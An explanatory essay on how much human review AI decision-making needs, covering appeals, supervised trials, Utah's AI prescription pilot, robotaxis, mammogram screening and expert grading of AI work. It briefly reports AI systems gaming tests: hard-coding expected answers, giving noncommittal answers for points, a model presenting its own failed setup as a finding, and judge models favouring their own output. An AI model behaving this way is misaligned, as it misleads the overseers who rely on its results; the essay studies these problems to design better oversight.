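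### Whether a person is owed regardless of the error rate

Many people object to machines making decisions of this kind. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies on legal, medical, military and driving decisions. Participants disliked leaving these decisions to a machine even when told that the outcome had been good, partly because they thought a machine could not fully think or feel. The aversion was hard to remove, though presenting the machine as more expert or giving it only an advisory role showed some promise.

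In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022), participants read about legal cases and rated how fair the procedure was. They considered a human judge fairer than an AI judge, but the gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and gave reasons that people could follow. An AI judge that did both could seem about as fair as a human judge who did neither. Participants favored the human judge more because they expected a person to be accurate and thorough than because they expected a person to understand them better. This suggests that part of the preference would fade if people knew that the AI made fewer mistakes.

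Attitudes also depend on the decision. *In AI we trust?*, a Dutch survey by Araujo, Helberger and colleagues (2020), found that respondents often rated decisions by AI as highly as those by human experts, or higher. People in the ICO's own research were generally comfortable with software that filters CVs, but wary of software that assesses their behaviour online. All these studies asked about hypothetical or general cases. Someone who has just lost her benefits may feel differently, and few studies require participants to accept a higher risk of error to get a human decision.

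A preference doesn't establish a right. Defenders of the second claim would say that, whatever surveys find, a person who loses her home is entitled to an answer from somebody who can understand what losing it means. The main objection is that honouring this right may harm other people. Suppose the agent would wrongly refuse 20 of 1,000 applicants and a lettings officer would wrongly refuse 40. If the company lets the officer decide out of respect for the applicants, 20 more of them will be wrongly refused, and it would be strange to tell those 20 that the company had treated them with greater dignity.

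This objection is convincing against having a person make every decision. It is weaker against giving everyone a hearing with a person, because the agent could propose each decision and the officer could meet anyone who objects, then correct the result if the applicant shows her something new. That would take the company some hours of work, but it need not add wrongful refusals if the officer overturns refusals only for good reason, not out of pity.

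A doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds shows the patients no more respect than software could. Anyone who makes the second claim, and so defends human review on grounds of dignity, should therefore object to this kind of review even if every denial was correct.

### Review before the decision and appeal after it

Appeals are cheap because few people use them, but for the same reason they miss many errors. Figures from Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the public health insurance for older Americans, show how much this matters. In 2026, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* examined requests for care in a nursing facility that insurers had turned down. The data cover 19 insurers in June 2024, and PALTmed (2026) notes that their denial rates ranged from 0.4 to 23 percent. KFF's *Medicare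 Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) adds figures for two more expensive kinds of care. The last column multiplies the two before it:

| Care that the insurer refused | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Share of all denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing facility | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Intensive rehabilitation | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term care hospital | 36% | 36% | 13% |

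Of every 1,000 patients whom an insurer refused a place in a nursing facility, 820 did not appeal. If many of those refusals were also wrong, the appeals corrected only a small part of the problem. But the 95 percent may not hold for patients who didn't appeal, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. KFF also suggests that insurers may reverse refusals to avoid an outside review that could lower their official quality rating. The "90 percent error rate" that critics attribute to nH Predict is also limited to appealed denials. Potter explains that it is an allegation, and according to the lawsuit only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. The 2024 figures can't be used to judge that tool either, since UnitedHealth says that its coordinators stopped using it for such requests in May 2023.

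The property company can compare reviewing refusals beforehand with allowing appeals by the share of wrongful refusals each would correct. A review corrects a share equal to the reviewer's catch rate. The share corrected on appeal is the proportion of wrongly refused applicants who appeal, multiplied by the proportion of them who win. Suppose the lettings officer would catch 40 percent of wrongful refusals beforehand, and 95 percent of justified appeals succeed. Appeals would then correct more wrongful refusals if more than about 42 percent of wrongly refused applicants appealed. Cigna estimated that 5 percent of people would appeal, and at that rate appeals would correct fewer than one wrongful refusal in 20.

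The company can raise that share by putting a reply button in the refusal message, explaining the reason in a sentence that the applicant can check, and not requiring a form. An appeal helps little if it comes after the harm is final. The first denial delayed rehabilitation and long-term hospital care by an average of five to six days, even though many patients won in the end. If the company keeps the flat open while it considers an appeal, the applicant loses little by being heard after the refusal.

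Being heard early still has some value of its own. Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990), in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, had students work towards a target set by an experimenter. Students who could give their opinion before the target was set considered the procedure fairest. Those who could speak only afterwards, when their opinion could no longer change the target, still considered it fairer than those who could not speak at all. An institution could abuse this result by holding hearings that change nothing, so it should also count how many decisions change after a hearing.

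Appeals can fail in ways that don't show up in their success rate. The Australian tribunal decided many individual cases correctly while the same formula went on producing debts, so someone has to be able to suspend a rule when several people win on the same ground. An institution might also learn to predict who will complain. The Senate subcommittee found that a UnitedHealthcare working group met in 2022 to explore using AI to predict which denials patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed. The company could use such a forecast to correct its mistakes early, or to refuse the people least likely to appeal. A landlord can guard against the second use by having someone reopen a random sample of uncontested refusals each month.

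A member of staff should check the arrears and speak to the tenant before an eviction notice goes out. An appeal afterwards is a poor substitute, because a frightened tenant may move out within days without telling anyone that the arrears were a bank error.

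## Trials under supervision, and how much evidence lets the person leave

The lettings officer checks the arrears before an eviction because the tenant could lose her home if they are wrong. Staff may check other steps only because the agent is new. When it starts scheduling repairs, nobody knows how often it will send an engineer to the wrong flat, so someone checks every booking at first. This is supervised adoption, and the company has to decide how many correct bookings it needs to see before staff check fewer.

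### Four stages

A cautious company could introduce an agent that pays contractors like this:

| Stage | What the agent does | What the bookkeeper does |
|---|---|---|
| Background running | Records the payment it would make | Pays the invoice as before, without seeing the agent's answer |
| Proposal | Prepares the payment | Approves, corrects or refuses it before any money moves |
| Action under full review | Makes the payment | Checks every payment afterwards |
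| Action under sampled review | Makes the payment | Checks a random share of payments |

Running the agent in the background gives the fairest comparison, because its answer can't influence the bookkeeper. When their answers differ, somebody still has to find out which one is right. But this stage is a poor test of long chains of actions. If the agent decides to ask an engineer to come on Tuesday, the request is never sent, so the company doesn't learn what the agent would do if the engineer declined.

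The biggest step is from proposing actions to taking them, because the agent's errors then take effect before anyone checks its work. For irreversible payments, the company could set a low spending limit at the start of this stage and raise it later.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the agent makes a serious error in a share *p* of cases, and reviewers check *n* cases. If the errors are independent, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. This chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. After *n* cases without a serious error, the company can therefore be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 3/*n*. Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) explained this "rule of three" to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

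After 250 clean cases, the upper bound on the error rate is 1.2 percent. The true rate may be far lower, but in an office that makes 5,000 payments a year, the record can't rule out 60 wrong ones. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean cases.

This assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they catch only a share *d*, they see errors at a rate of *p* × *d*, and the bound becomes 3/(*n* × *d*):

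| Cases with no error found | Reviewers catch everything | Reviewers catch 60% | Reviewers catch 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.40% | 1.8% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.017% | 0.074% |

The last column uses the catch rate of the testers who approved a coding agent's commands. With reviewers like them, an agent could get one case in twelve wrong and still complete 250 cases without a reviewer finding an error. At 5,000 payments a year, showing that the error rate is below one in 1,360 would take six years with reviewers who catch 13.6 percent of errors, but ten months with auditors who catch nearly all of them. A company that wants to end supervision soon should therefore pay for careful reviews during the trial, and plant errors to measure how many its reviewers catch.

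A trial can also continue after an error. With one serious error, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and with two, 6.3. But the company must not restart the count after each error and wait for a clean run. An agent that gets 2 percent of payments wrong has less than a 1 percent chance of getting 250 in a row right, but if the company keeps restarting, the agent will pass after about 7,800 payments on average.

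### When the old record stops counting

The calculation applies to future cases only if they resemble the reviewed ones and the same system handles them. Suppose reviewers found no errors in 5,000 payments, but only 250 of those went to new or changed bank accounts. If the reviewers missed nothing, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.06 percent for payments overall and 1.2 percent for payments to those accounts. If the company then takes over another landlord's flats and has to pay dozens of unfamiliar contractors, the 1.2 percent figure is the relevant one.

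The agent's past record is also weaker evidence once its model changes. A new model may make fewer errors on average and still fail on invoices that the old one read correctly. The company can test the new version on stored invoices whose correct answers it knows, then review real payments for a while. It also needs to know when the agent's supplier changes the model. Users of coding agents tend to grant more freedom as they gain experience, but experience with a product is little evidence of how a version released last week will perform.

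Even an unchanged system may not handle the same case the same way twice. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (2026) at Google gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

Scattered errors can produce a gap of this size. A model that is right 97 percent of the time on each of five independent tries gets all five right only 86 percent of the time. If it always failed the same 3 percent of questions and never failed the others, it would still get 97 percent of the questions right on all five tries. Kelly and colleagues built their test from questions that some model had already answered wrongly, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary office work.

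A tenant who reports a leak in March and another in June could get a plumber the first time and a locksmith the second, so one correct booking doesn't prove that the agent can handle leaks. While the agent runs in the background, the company can give it each stored request ten times with small changes in wording. This takes little staff time because the right answer is already known.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

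Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew prescriptions through an AI system from Doctronic. The patient proves her identity and photographs the label of her medicine. The system looks up her prescription history and asks about symptoms, side effects and other drugs. It can then send a renewal to a pharmacy or pass the case to a doctor. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports a price of $4 and a list of about 190 medicines. The state has agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules against the company during the trial.

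Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), citing Politico, reports that Doctronic requires doctors to review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class before full automation. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) counts patients instead. Doctors review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy, and every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it does. They then review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* gives the same numbers of patients. The agreement has no rule for each drug class, though Doctronic may have chosen to apply a stricter rule than the agreement requires.

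The difference matters because the contract sorts the medicines into nine groups, from heart drugs to eye drops. If 250 patients each renewed one prescription and the renewals were spread evenly, doctors would review about 28 cases per group. Even if they found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 11 percent in each group. The rule that Axios reported would lower that bound to 1.2 percent, but doctors would have to review 2,250 renewals.

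Doctors approved every renewal in January, when Fortune (2026) called the programme the first in the US to give an AI clinical authority without human oversight. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and recommended suspending the programme. The state refused. Officials argued in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the programme was already safe because a doctor reviewed each decision, and that the company had to demonstrate "consistent safety" before the second phase.

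In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon. But seven months into the trial, the program was still in its first phase, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. From January to September, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests, according to Nonalgorithmic, which cites data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained. At that pace, 2,250 reviewed renewals would take nearly three years, but the agreement lasts twelve months.

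Fierce Healthcare also reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the first doctor agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. If the first doctor wanted more information, a second one looked at the case. At least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate in 97 percent of cases. When the AI declined to renew, doctors thought it was too cautious 31 percent of the time.

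The 97 percent figure is weaker evidence than it seems. The second doctor saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could overturn a reported error but could not find one that the first doctor had missed. The doctors also worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a recent kidney problem, a doctor could approve the renewal without learning of it. To estimate what the first doctors missed, the trial would need independent doctors to recheck a random sample of approved renewals using the patients' full medical records.

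By September, two doctors had both raised safety concerns about 13 of the reviewed renewals, according to Nonalgorithmic. If 600 renewals were reviewed, that is about 2 percent, with an upper bound of 3.4 percent before any correction for missed errors. But a safety concern isn't necessarily a serious error. About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* described the disagreements up to then as posing no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents by then.

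The contract lists what the company has to measure in each phase, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but it sets no pass marks. The company and the medical board could disagree about whether 97 percent agreement is enough to start the second phase or whether it should be 99, because they accepted no figure in advance.

The system has also changed during the trial. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list of drugs and asking patients on blood thinners about bleeding before each refill. The State of Utah's later slides, *Healthcare AI*, report that one drug has been removed and that an independent evaluation has begun. These changes probably make renewals safer. But one of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to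 approve more requests after doctors found it overly cautious. That would make the earlier reviews less informative, because the new version would approve cases that the old one had passed to a doctor.

Accounts of the second phase also differ, with the contract having doctors check every renewal for 1,000 patients and Fierce Healthcare describing a 10 percent sample. If each patient has one renewal and reviewers catch every error, 1,000 clean checks would put the upper bound on the error rate at 0.3 percent, and 100 would put it at 3 percent.

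Supporters of the trial can reasonably reply that ordinary renewals are not very careful either. The state's memorandum describes doctors who approve refills from a queue with little review of recent test results. According to the slides, the reviewers agree with the AI about as often as they agree with each other. If ordinary renewals are wrong 3 percent of the time, an AI that is wrong 2 percent of the time would be an improvement. To show that the AI is more accurate, Utah would need the same independent doctors to examine ordinary renewals too.

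In October the state authorised an AI system to take on a new task, issuing first prescriptions for acne, and went back to full review. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports that doctors must review every case. The state can learn little about first prescriptions from renewals, because in a renewal, another clinician has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug.

### Cars without a driver

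Robotaxi companies have already removed the safety driver. Waymo began testing cars with nobody at the wheel on public roads in Arizona in 2017, and opened driverless rides to the public there in October 2020.

Counting deaths could not have shown that the cars were safe enough. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the same statistics to American roads, where about 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that its cars did no worse than that rate, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

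Waymo had far fewer miles than that. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) covers 6.1 million miles with trained drivers aboard and 65,000 miles without them. The cars were in 18 collisions or minor contacts. The researchers, who worked for Waymo, also simulated what would have happened if the safety drivers had not taken over, and counted another 29 in the simulations.

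In a supervised trial, a good supervisor prevents the errors the trial is supposed to count. The simulations address this problem, and the property company can address it by recording each payment the bookkeeper stops as an error the agent would have made. Waymo's record still could not rule out a death rate about 45 times that of human drivers, so Waymo also had to rely on less serious crashes, simulated traffic and tests on closed tracks.

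Stronger evidence came after the drivers had left. Kusano and colleagues (2025), also at Waymo, compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. They found 85 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, though such crashes were rare enough that the true reduction could be much smaller. A good average can also hide a specific weakness. In December 2025, after its fleet had driven more than 100 million miles without a driver, Waymo recalled its software because cars had passed stopped school buses.

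Cruise, a competitor owned by General Motors, had to return to human supervision after a crash. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended the company's driverless permits, and Cruise resumed work the following year with people at the wheel. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

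Waymo's cars still get help from remote staff. According to the company's *Fleet response* (2024), a car in a confusing situation, such as a partly closed road, can send a question to a person, who sees its camera images and answers or suggests a path. The car keeps driving itself and can reject the suggestion. In February 2026, Waymo told a US senator that about 70 of these assistants were on duty at any time, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. That is more than 40 cars per assistant, too many for them to watch for every mistake.

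### Breast screening with one reader fewer

In many European screening programmes, two radiologists independently examine each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Swedish researchers have tested whether AI can take over part of this work.

Dembrower and colleagues (2023) had two radiologists and an AI system each assess mammograms from 55,581 women in Stockholm. If any of the three saw something suspicious, radiologists discussed the case and decided whether to call the woman back. Because all three assessed every woman's mammograms, the researchers could calculate what different pairs would have found. One radiologist and the AI would have found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for the two radiologists. The hospital could thus test a smaller role for radiologists without removing either of them from any woman's screening.

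The larger MASAI trial did withdraw one of the two readers for lower-risk mammograms. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary double reading or to a procedure in which AI first rated the risk of cancer. Two radiologists then read the mammograms with the highest risk score, and one read the rest. The radiologists saw the AI's markings. The AI procedure required 44 percent fewer readings than double reading and found 29 percent more cancers.

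Finding more cancers did not settle the matter, because some of them might never have caused harm and the procedure might still have missed dangerous ones. So the researchers waited two years and counted the cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings. Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The true difference with AI could plausibly be anywhere from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the new procedure if they could rule out an increase of more than 20 percent, so it passed narrowly.

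MASAI provides much better evidence than Utah has so far. It had a comparison group, a pass mark and a measure of missed errors that did not depend on the reviewers noticing them. It supports having only one radiologist read most mammograms, but not removing radiologists entirely, since at least one read every mammogram in the trial. A company can copy the method where errors eventually surface by themselves. For example, an unpaid contractor will complain within weeks, so the property company can wait two months before it counts a payment as correct. This works less well for overpayments, which a contractor may quietly keep.

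### Supervision that never ends, or ends for the wrong reason

If nobody sets a condition for ending a review, it tends to continue, because a manager who stops it gets blamed for the next wrong payment, and keeping it only takes some of the bookkeeper's time. The company then keeps paying for a review that prevents less and less harm as the agent improves.

Supervision may also end because the reviewers can't keep up. Suppose the bookkeeper can check 30 payments a day and the agent prepares 60. After ten working days, 300 payments are waiting and contractors are threatening to stop work. The manager turns off the review, although nobody has learned anything new about the agent's error rate. A backlog is most likely during a cold spell, when many pipes burst and the company hires unfamiliar contractors. Wrong payments are also more likely then.

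The $4 fee in Utah creates a similar pressure. If a doctor's time cost $120 an hour, two minutes of review would use up the whole fee. A company that loses money on every reviewed renewal has a reason to want the review to end, whatever the results.

During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights, but some first asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe. So many requests arrived at once that answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the traffic jams. Waymo later said that it had introduced these confirmations as a precaution in its early days and was now adapting them to a larger fleet. Reviewing sooner whether the cars still needed to ask might have prevented some of the delay.

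The property company can avoid both failures by writing an exit rule before the trial starts. For payments under £500 to unchanged bank accounts, it might look like this:

| Part of the rule | Example |
|---|---|
| System covered | One named version of the agent, with its current instructions |
| Serious error | The wrong recipient, a duplicate payment, or an overpayment of more than £50 |
| Evidence required | 3,000 payments checked against original documents, by reviewers who catch at least 80% of planted errors |
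| Pass mark | No more than one serious error |
| After a pass | Random checks of 5% of payments |
| Return to full review | A new model, a new kind of payment, or two serious errors within three months |
| If reviewers fall behind | The agent receives fewer invoices, and staff pay the rest |
| Deadline | After one year without a pass, the manager redesigns the agent's task or withdraws it |

With one error found, the upper bound is 4.7/(3,000 × 0.8), or about 0.2 percent. If a wrong payment loses at most £500, the expected loss is below £1 per payment, less than the cost of a review. The same bound would be far too high for payments of £20,000.

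Random checks afterwards can reveal a sudden decline but not a rare error. When the agent makes 400 of these payments a month, the bookkeeper checks 20 of them. If the error rate jumps to 10 percent, she has a 12 percent chance of missing the change in the first month, even if she catches every error in the payments she checks. At an error rate of one in 1,000, she would find an error about once in four years. The company therefore also needs to follow up contractors' complaints and compare its accounts with its bank statements.

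Some tasks come up too rarely for this kind of exit rule. The company sends about five eviction notices a week, or 260 a year. Even if reviewers caught every error, it would need about 115 years of error-free notices to show that fewer than one in 10,000 is wrong.

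## Expert grading of work whose quality is hard to test

An exit rule counts errors, so it works only if a reviewer can tell whether a piece of work contains one. A payment to the wrong contractor is clearly an error. But a letter the agent writes to a tenant who has fallen behind on rent after a death in the family can be bad even if every fact in it is right. An experienced manager would notice, but no automatic test measures the quality of such a letter well.

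### Why some standards resist testing

People often can't put their standards into words. A manager may feel that a letter is cold without being able to name a rule it breaks. If she writes rules such as expressing sympathy and giving a telephone number, the agent can follow them all and still produce a cold letter.

Quality can also depend on circumstances that nobody mentioned. In one task from Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of agents on tax work, a woman who moved out of her flat in August 2024 asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly answered that she would meet the residence requirement for a large tax break on either date, but left out that she would stop meeting it around the end of August 2027. That matters if the sale falls through and she has to find another buyer. A test that only checked the answer against the correct one would have passed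 it.

Some faults in code cause problems only when someone later changes it. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to create one function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines directly. The user sees the same text either way. But if a programmer later changes the function so that it also saves warnings to a file, the file will contain only the first line of that warning. Programmers use the term maintainability for how easily and safely someone can change code.

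A measure can also lose its value once it becomes a target. Mercor (2026), a company that tests agents on professional tasks, found that models were raising their scores by giving noncommittal answers, and had to change the test so that such answers no longer earned points.

Research judgment is hard to test for several of these reasons at once. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. GPT-6 Astra set the models' output limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A test that checked whether the experiment ran and the percentages added up would not have caught this mistake, because someone had to ask whether the result was plausible.

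### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Software offers the best evidence on how much automatic tests miss, because open-source projects have maintainers who decide which changes to merge into the official version. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, gives an agent a problem reported in one of these projects and runs tests on the agent's solution. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 solutions to 95 problems, written by five models from 2024 and 2025. Of these solutions, 265 had passed the tests.

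The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written solutions that the projects had merged years before. They did not know who or what had written any of the solutions they reviewed. They accepted only 68 percent of the human ones, so METR treated 68 percent as a full score. A model with a 34 percent acceptance rate would score 50.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI solutions that passed the tests. On average, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their work than when automatic tests did. Some rejected solutions did not fix the problem or broke something else, and better tests could have caught those. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions.

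METR does not conclude that the models could not write acceptable code. The models had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. The newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also more than a year old. The gap may be somewhat smaller than it looks if the tests also rejected good solutions. METR found this for only one of 27 problems it checked, but OpenAI found that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

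In a smaller trial in 2025, METR's own staff reviewed four test-passing changes by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found none ready to merge. The human solutions to those tasks changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later study, and larger changes leave more room for bad design.

### Turning a maintainer's judgment into a test

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has tried to build what the maintainers know into a benchmark called FrontierCode. It combines several kinds of check:

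| Quality | How FrontierCode checks it |
|---|---|
| The change solves the problem | It runs tests. For open-ended tasks, a language model first adapts them to details such as the names the agent chose. |
| The agent's own tests are useful | It runs them on the old, faulty code, where they have to fail. |
| The agent changed only what it needed to | It limits which files and how many lines the agent may change. |
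| The change fits the project technically | It runs the project's own build and style checks. |
| The code is readable and well designed | A language model compares it with a written criterion. |

Maintainers decide which criteria are blockers, meaning they would not merge a change that failed one. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero; otherwise, it earns points for each criterion it meets.

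The original version, from June 2026, had 150 tasks. More than 20 maintainers wrote them and spent over 40 hours on each. They tested their criteria with a wrong solution designed to pass, then with a correct but unusual one that the criteria might unfairly reject. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that choosing and weighting the criteria is subjective, but they don't report how often two maintainers of the same project would choose the same blockers.

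Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks and stricter criteria in October. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at launch, 45.5 percent, compared with 54.6 percent on the previous version. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. These scores are not the share of changes a maintainer would merge. A blocked solution scores zero and no solution can score more than 100, so the share of solutions that passed every blocker is at least as high as the score.

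Cognition keeps the benchmark's tasks secret so that models can't train on them, but this also makes it hard for outsiders to check the grading. *FrontierCode 1.1*, a review by the research institute Epoch AI, gives the benchmark's earlier version the verdict "Not enough info".

FrontierCode shows that people can turn much of an expert's judgment into tests, but this takes 40 hours per task, or 6,000 hours for 150 tasks. If reviewing a change takes half an hour, the maintainers could have reviewed 12,000 changes in that time. The effort makes sense for a benchmark because many models attempt the same tasks. In daily work every change is different, so a company can't write new criteria for each one, but it can reuse general checks, such as requiring that the agent's tests fail on the old code.

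### Epoch AI's grading of its own work

Epoch AI has also tested whether models could do its employees' jobs. In an early trial, one of its researchers gave agents three tasks based mainly on his own work, and they failed all three. The institute then ran a larger test in October 2026, in which six models attempted 11 tasks covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got roughly the information a new employee would get and had one attempt at each task, without help.

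The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria Epoch applies to its staff. But Hong and colleagues count every task as failed, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work if an employee had submitted it. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart, unlike the clean one a staff designer made. An employee can still use such work as a draft, but has to find the faults first.

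In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for newer models. Again, none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the contractor level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop at their first attempt and overlook the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

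This is a small set of tasks from one organisation, which judged the results by its own taste. The summary of the October test does not include how often two graders agreed, so small differences between models may mean little. But employees do have to satisfy their employer's taste, and a chart that Epoch's editors won't publish is no use to Epoch, even if another institute would have published it.

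The results could soon be out of date. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch has partly automated that step in its own work. Agents have also improved on the Remote Labor Index, in which human evaluators compare AI work on freelance projects with a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5 percent of projects when the index began, and that Claude Fable 5 later did so on 15.8 percent.

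### AI models as judges of quality

A company could use a second AI model instead of a person to grade the work. RAND, an American research institute, found that a model with a single scoring guide sometimes graded as accurately as people without expert knowledge, at less than a thousandth of the cost. Splitting the guide into separate criteria made the grades less accurate.

*Automated Grader Agreement Ceiling* describes a grader based on GPT-5 that judged complex professional work. The grader agreed with human experts 66 percent of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71 percent of the time. On these figures, replacing one expert with the grader would reduce agreement only slightly.

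However, agreement with the experts was highest for work by weaker models, which is easier to tell apart from a person's. The grader, which OpenAI made, also matched the experts less well on work by OpenAI's capable models. A grader may therefore look reliable in early trials and become less reliable as the agent improves.

A more capable judge does not necessarily solve this. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more capable models favored their own work as much as less capable ones did, and sometimes more. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) found only a slight preference for stories from the judge's own model family, but judges that developers had trained to have different characters gave different scores to identical stories. A judge from another company may reduce self-preference,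 but the property company would still be adopting someone else's idea of what makes a letter kind.

The company can find out how much this matters by having the AI judge grade letters that its managers have already graded without seeing each other's marks. The set should include some fluent letters that the managers disliked, because a language model is most likely to approve those.

### Teams that ship code nobody has read

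Some software teams have dropped human code review or made it optional. In *Harness engineering* (2026), OpenAI describes a team that began with three engineers and built an internal product in five months without writing any code by hand. Its agents produced about a million lines in roughly 1,500 merged changes. People could review a change but didn't have to, and agents came to do almost all of the reviewing. OpenAI estimates that building the product by hand would have taken about ten times as long.

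The engineers put their judgment into rules instead. They described the product's design in documents that the agents could read, and wrote automatic checks to reject code that broke the design. For a while they still spent every Friday cleaning up poor code. Then they wrote down their principles and had agents search for violations and propose repairs.

In February 2026, StrongDM, which makes software that controls access to companies' servers and databases, described a "software factory" in which people may not write or review code. The team had noticed that agents could pass a narrow test by writing code that always returned the expected answer, so it wrote scenarios describing what a user wants to accomplish and stored them where the coding agents couldn't see them. An AI model estimates how many of the runs through these scenarios would satisfy the user. The team also built imitations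 of services such as Slack and Okta to run the scenarios thousands of times without using the real services.

Hidden scenarios defend well against agents that write code just to pass the tests. They test whether the software does what users want now, but they don't directly test whether someone can safely change it in two years. Neither company compared its product with one that people had reviewed, and neither published a rate of serious faults. OpenAI acknowledges that it does not yet know how the design of a product written entirely by agents will hold up over several years.

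Both teams could reply that maintainers judge code by how easily people can read it, which matters less if only agents will ever change it. METR also expects maintainers' standards to shift as agents write and review more code. This is a serious argument, but it can be tested. Every month, the team could give an agent the same ten typical changes to make in a copy of the current program, and record the cost and the number of things that break. If both keep rising although the program hasn't grown much, the code is becoming harder to maintain, regardless of how readable people find it.

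### What one reviewer adds when experts disagree

METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the human solutions that their projects had once accepted. If experts disagree that much, one reviewer's approval may not be reliable evidence of quality.

A calculation with partly invented figures suggests that it can. Suppose an agent produces 100 changes that pass the tests, and most maintainers would consider 50 of them good enough. A reviewer accepts 68 percent of the good ones, as in METR's study, and 20 percent of the bad ones:

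| Arrangement | Good changes merged | Bad changes merged | Bad share of merged changes | Good changes sent back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 50 | 50 | 50% | 0 |
| One reviewer | 34 | 10 | 23% | 16 |
| Two independent reviewers who must both agree | 23 | 2 | 8% | 27 |

One inconsistent reviewer more than halves the share of bad changes. A second reviewer reduces it further, but together they send back more than half of the good work. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a bad change does and how easily the agent can try again.

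The disagreement in METR's study was also milder than it might seem from the 68 percent. On average, the maintainers thought the human solutions were about 90 percent of the way to ready, so they often disagreed about finishing touches rather than whether the solution was any good. A company could tell its reviewers to hold work only for faults they can name, not for matters of taste.

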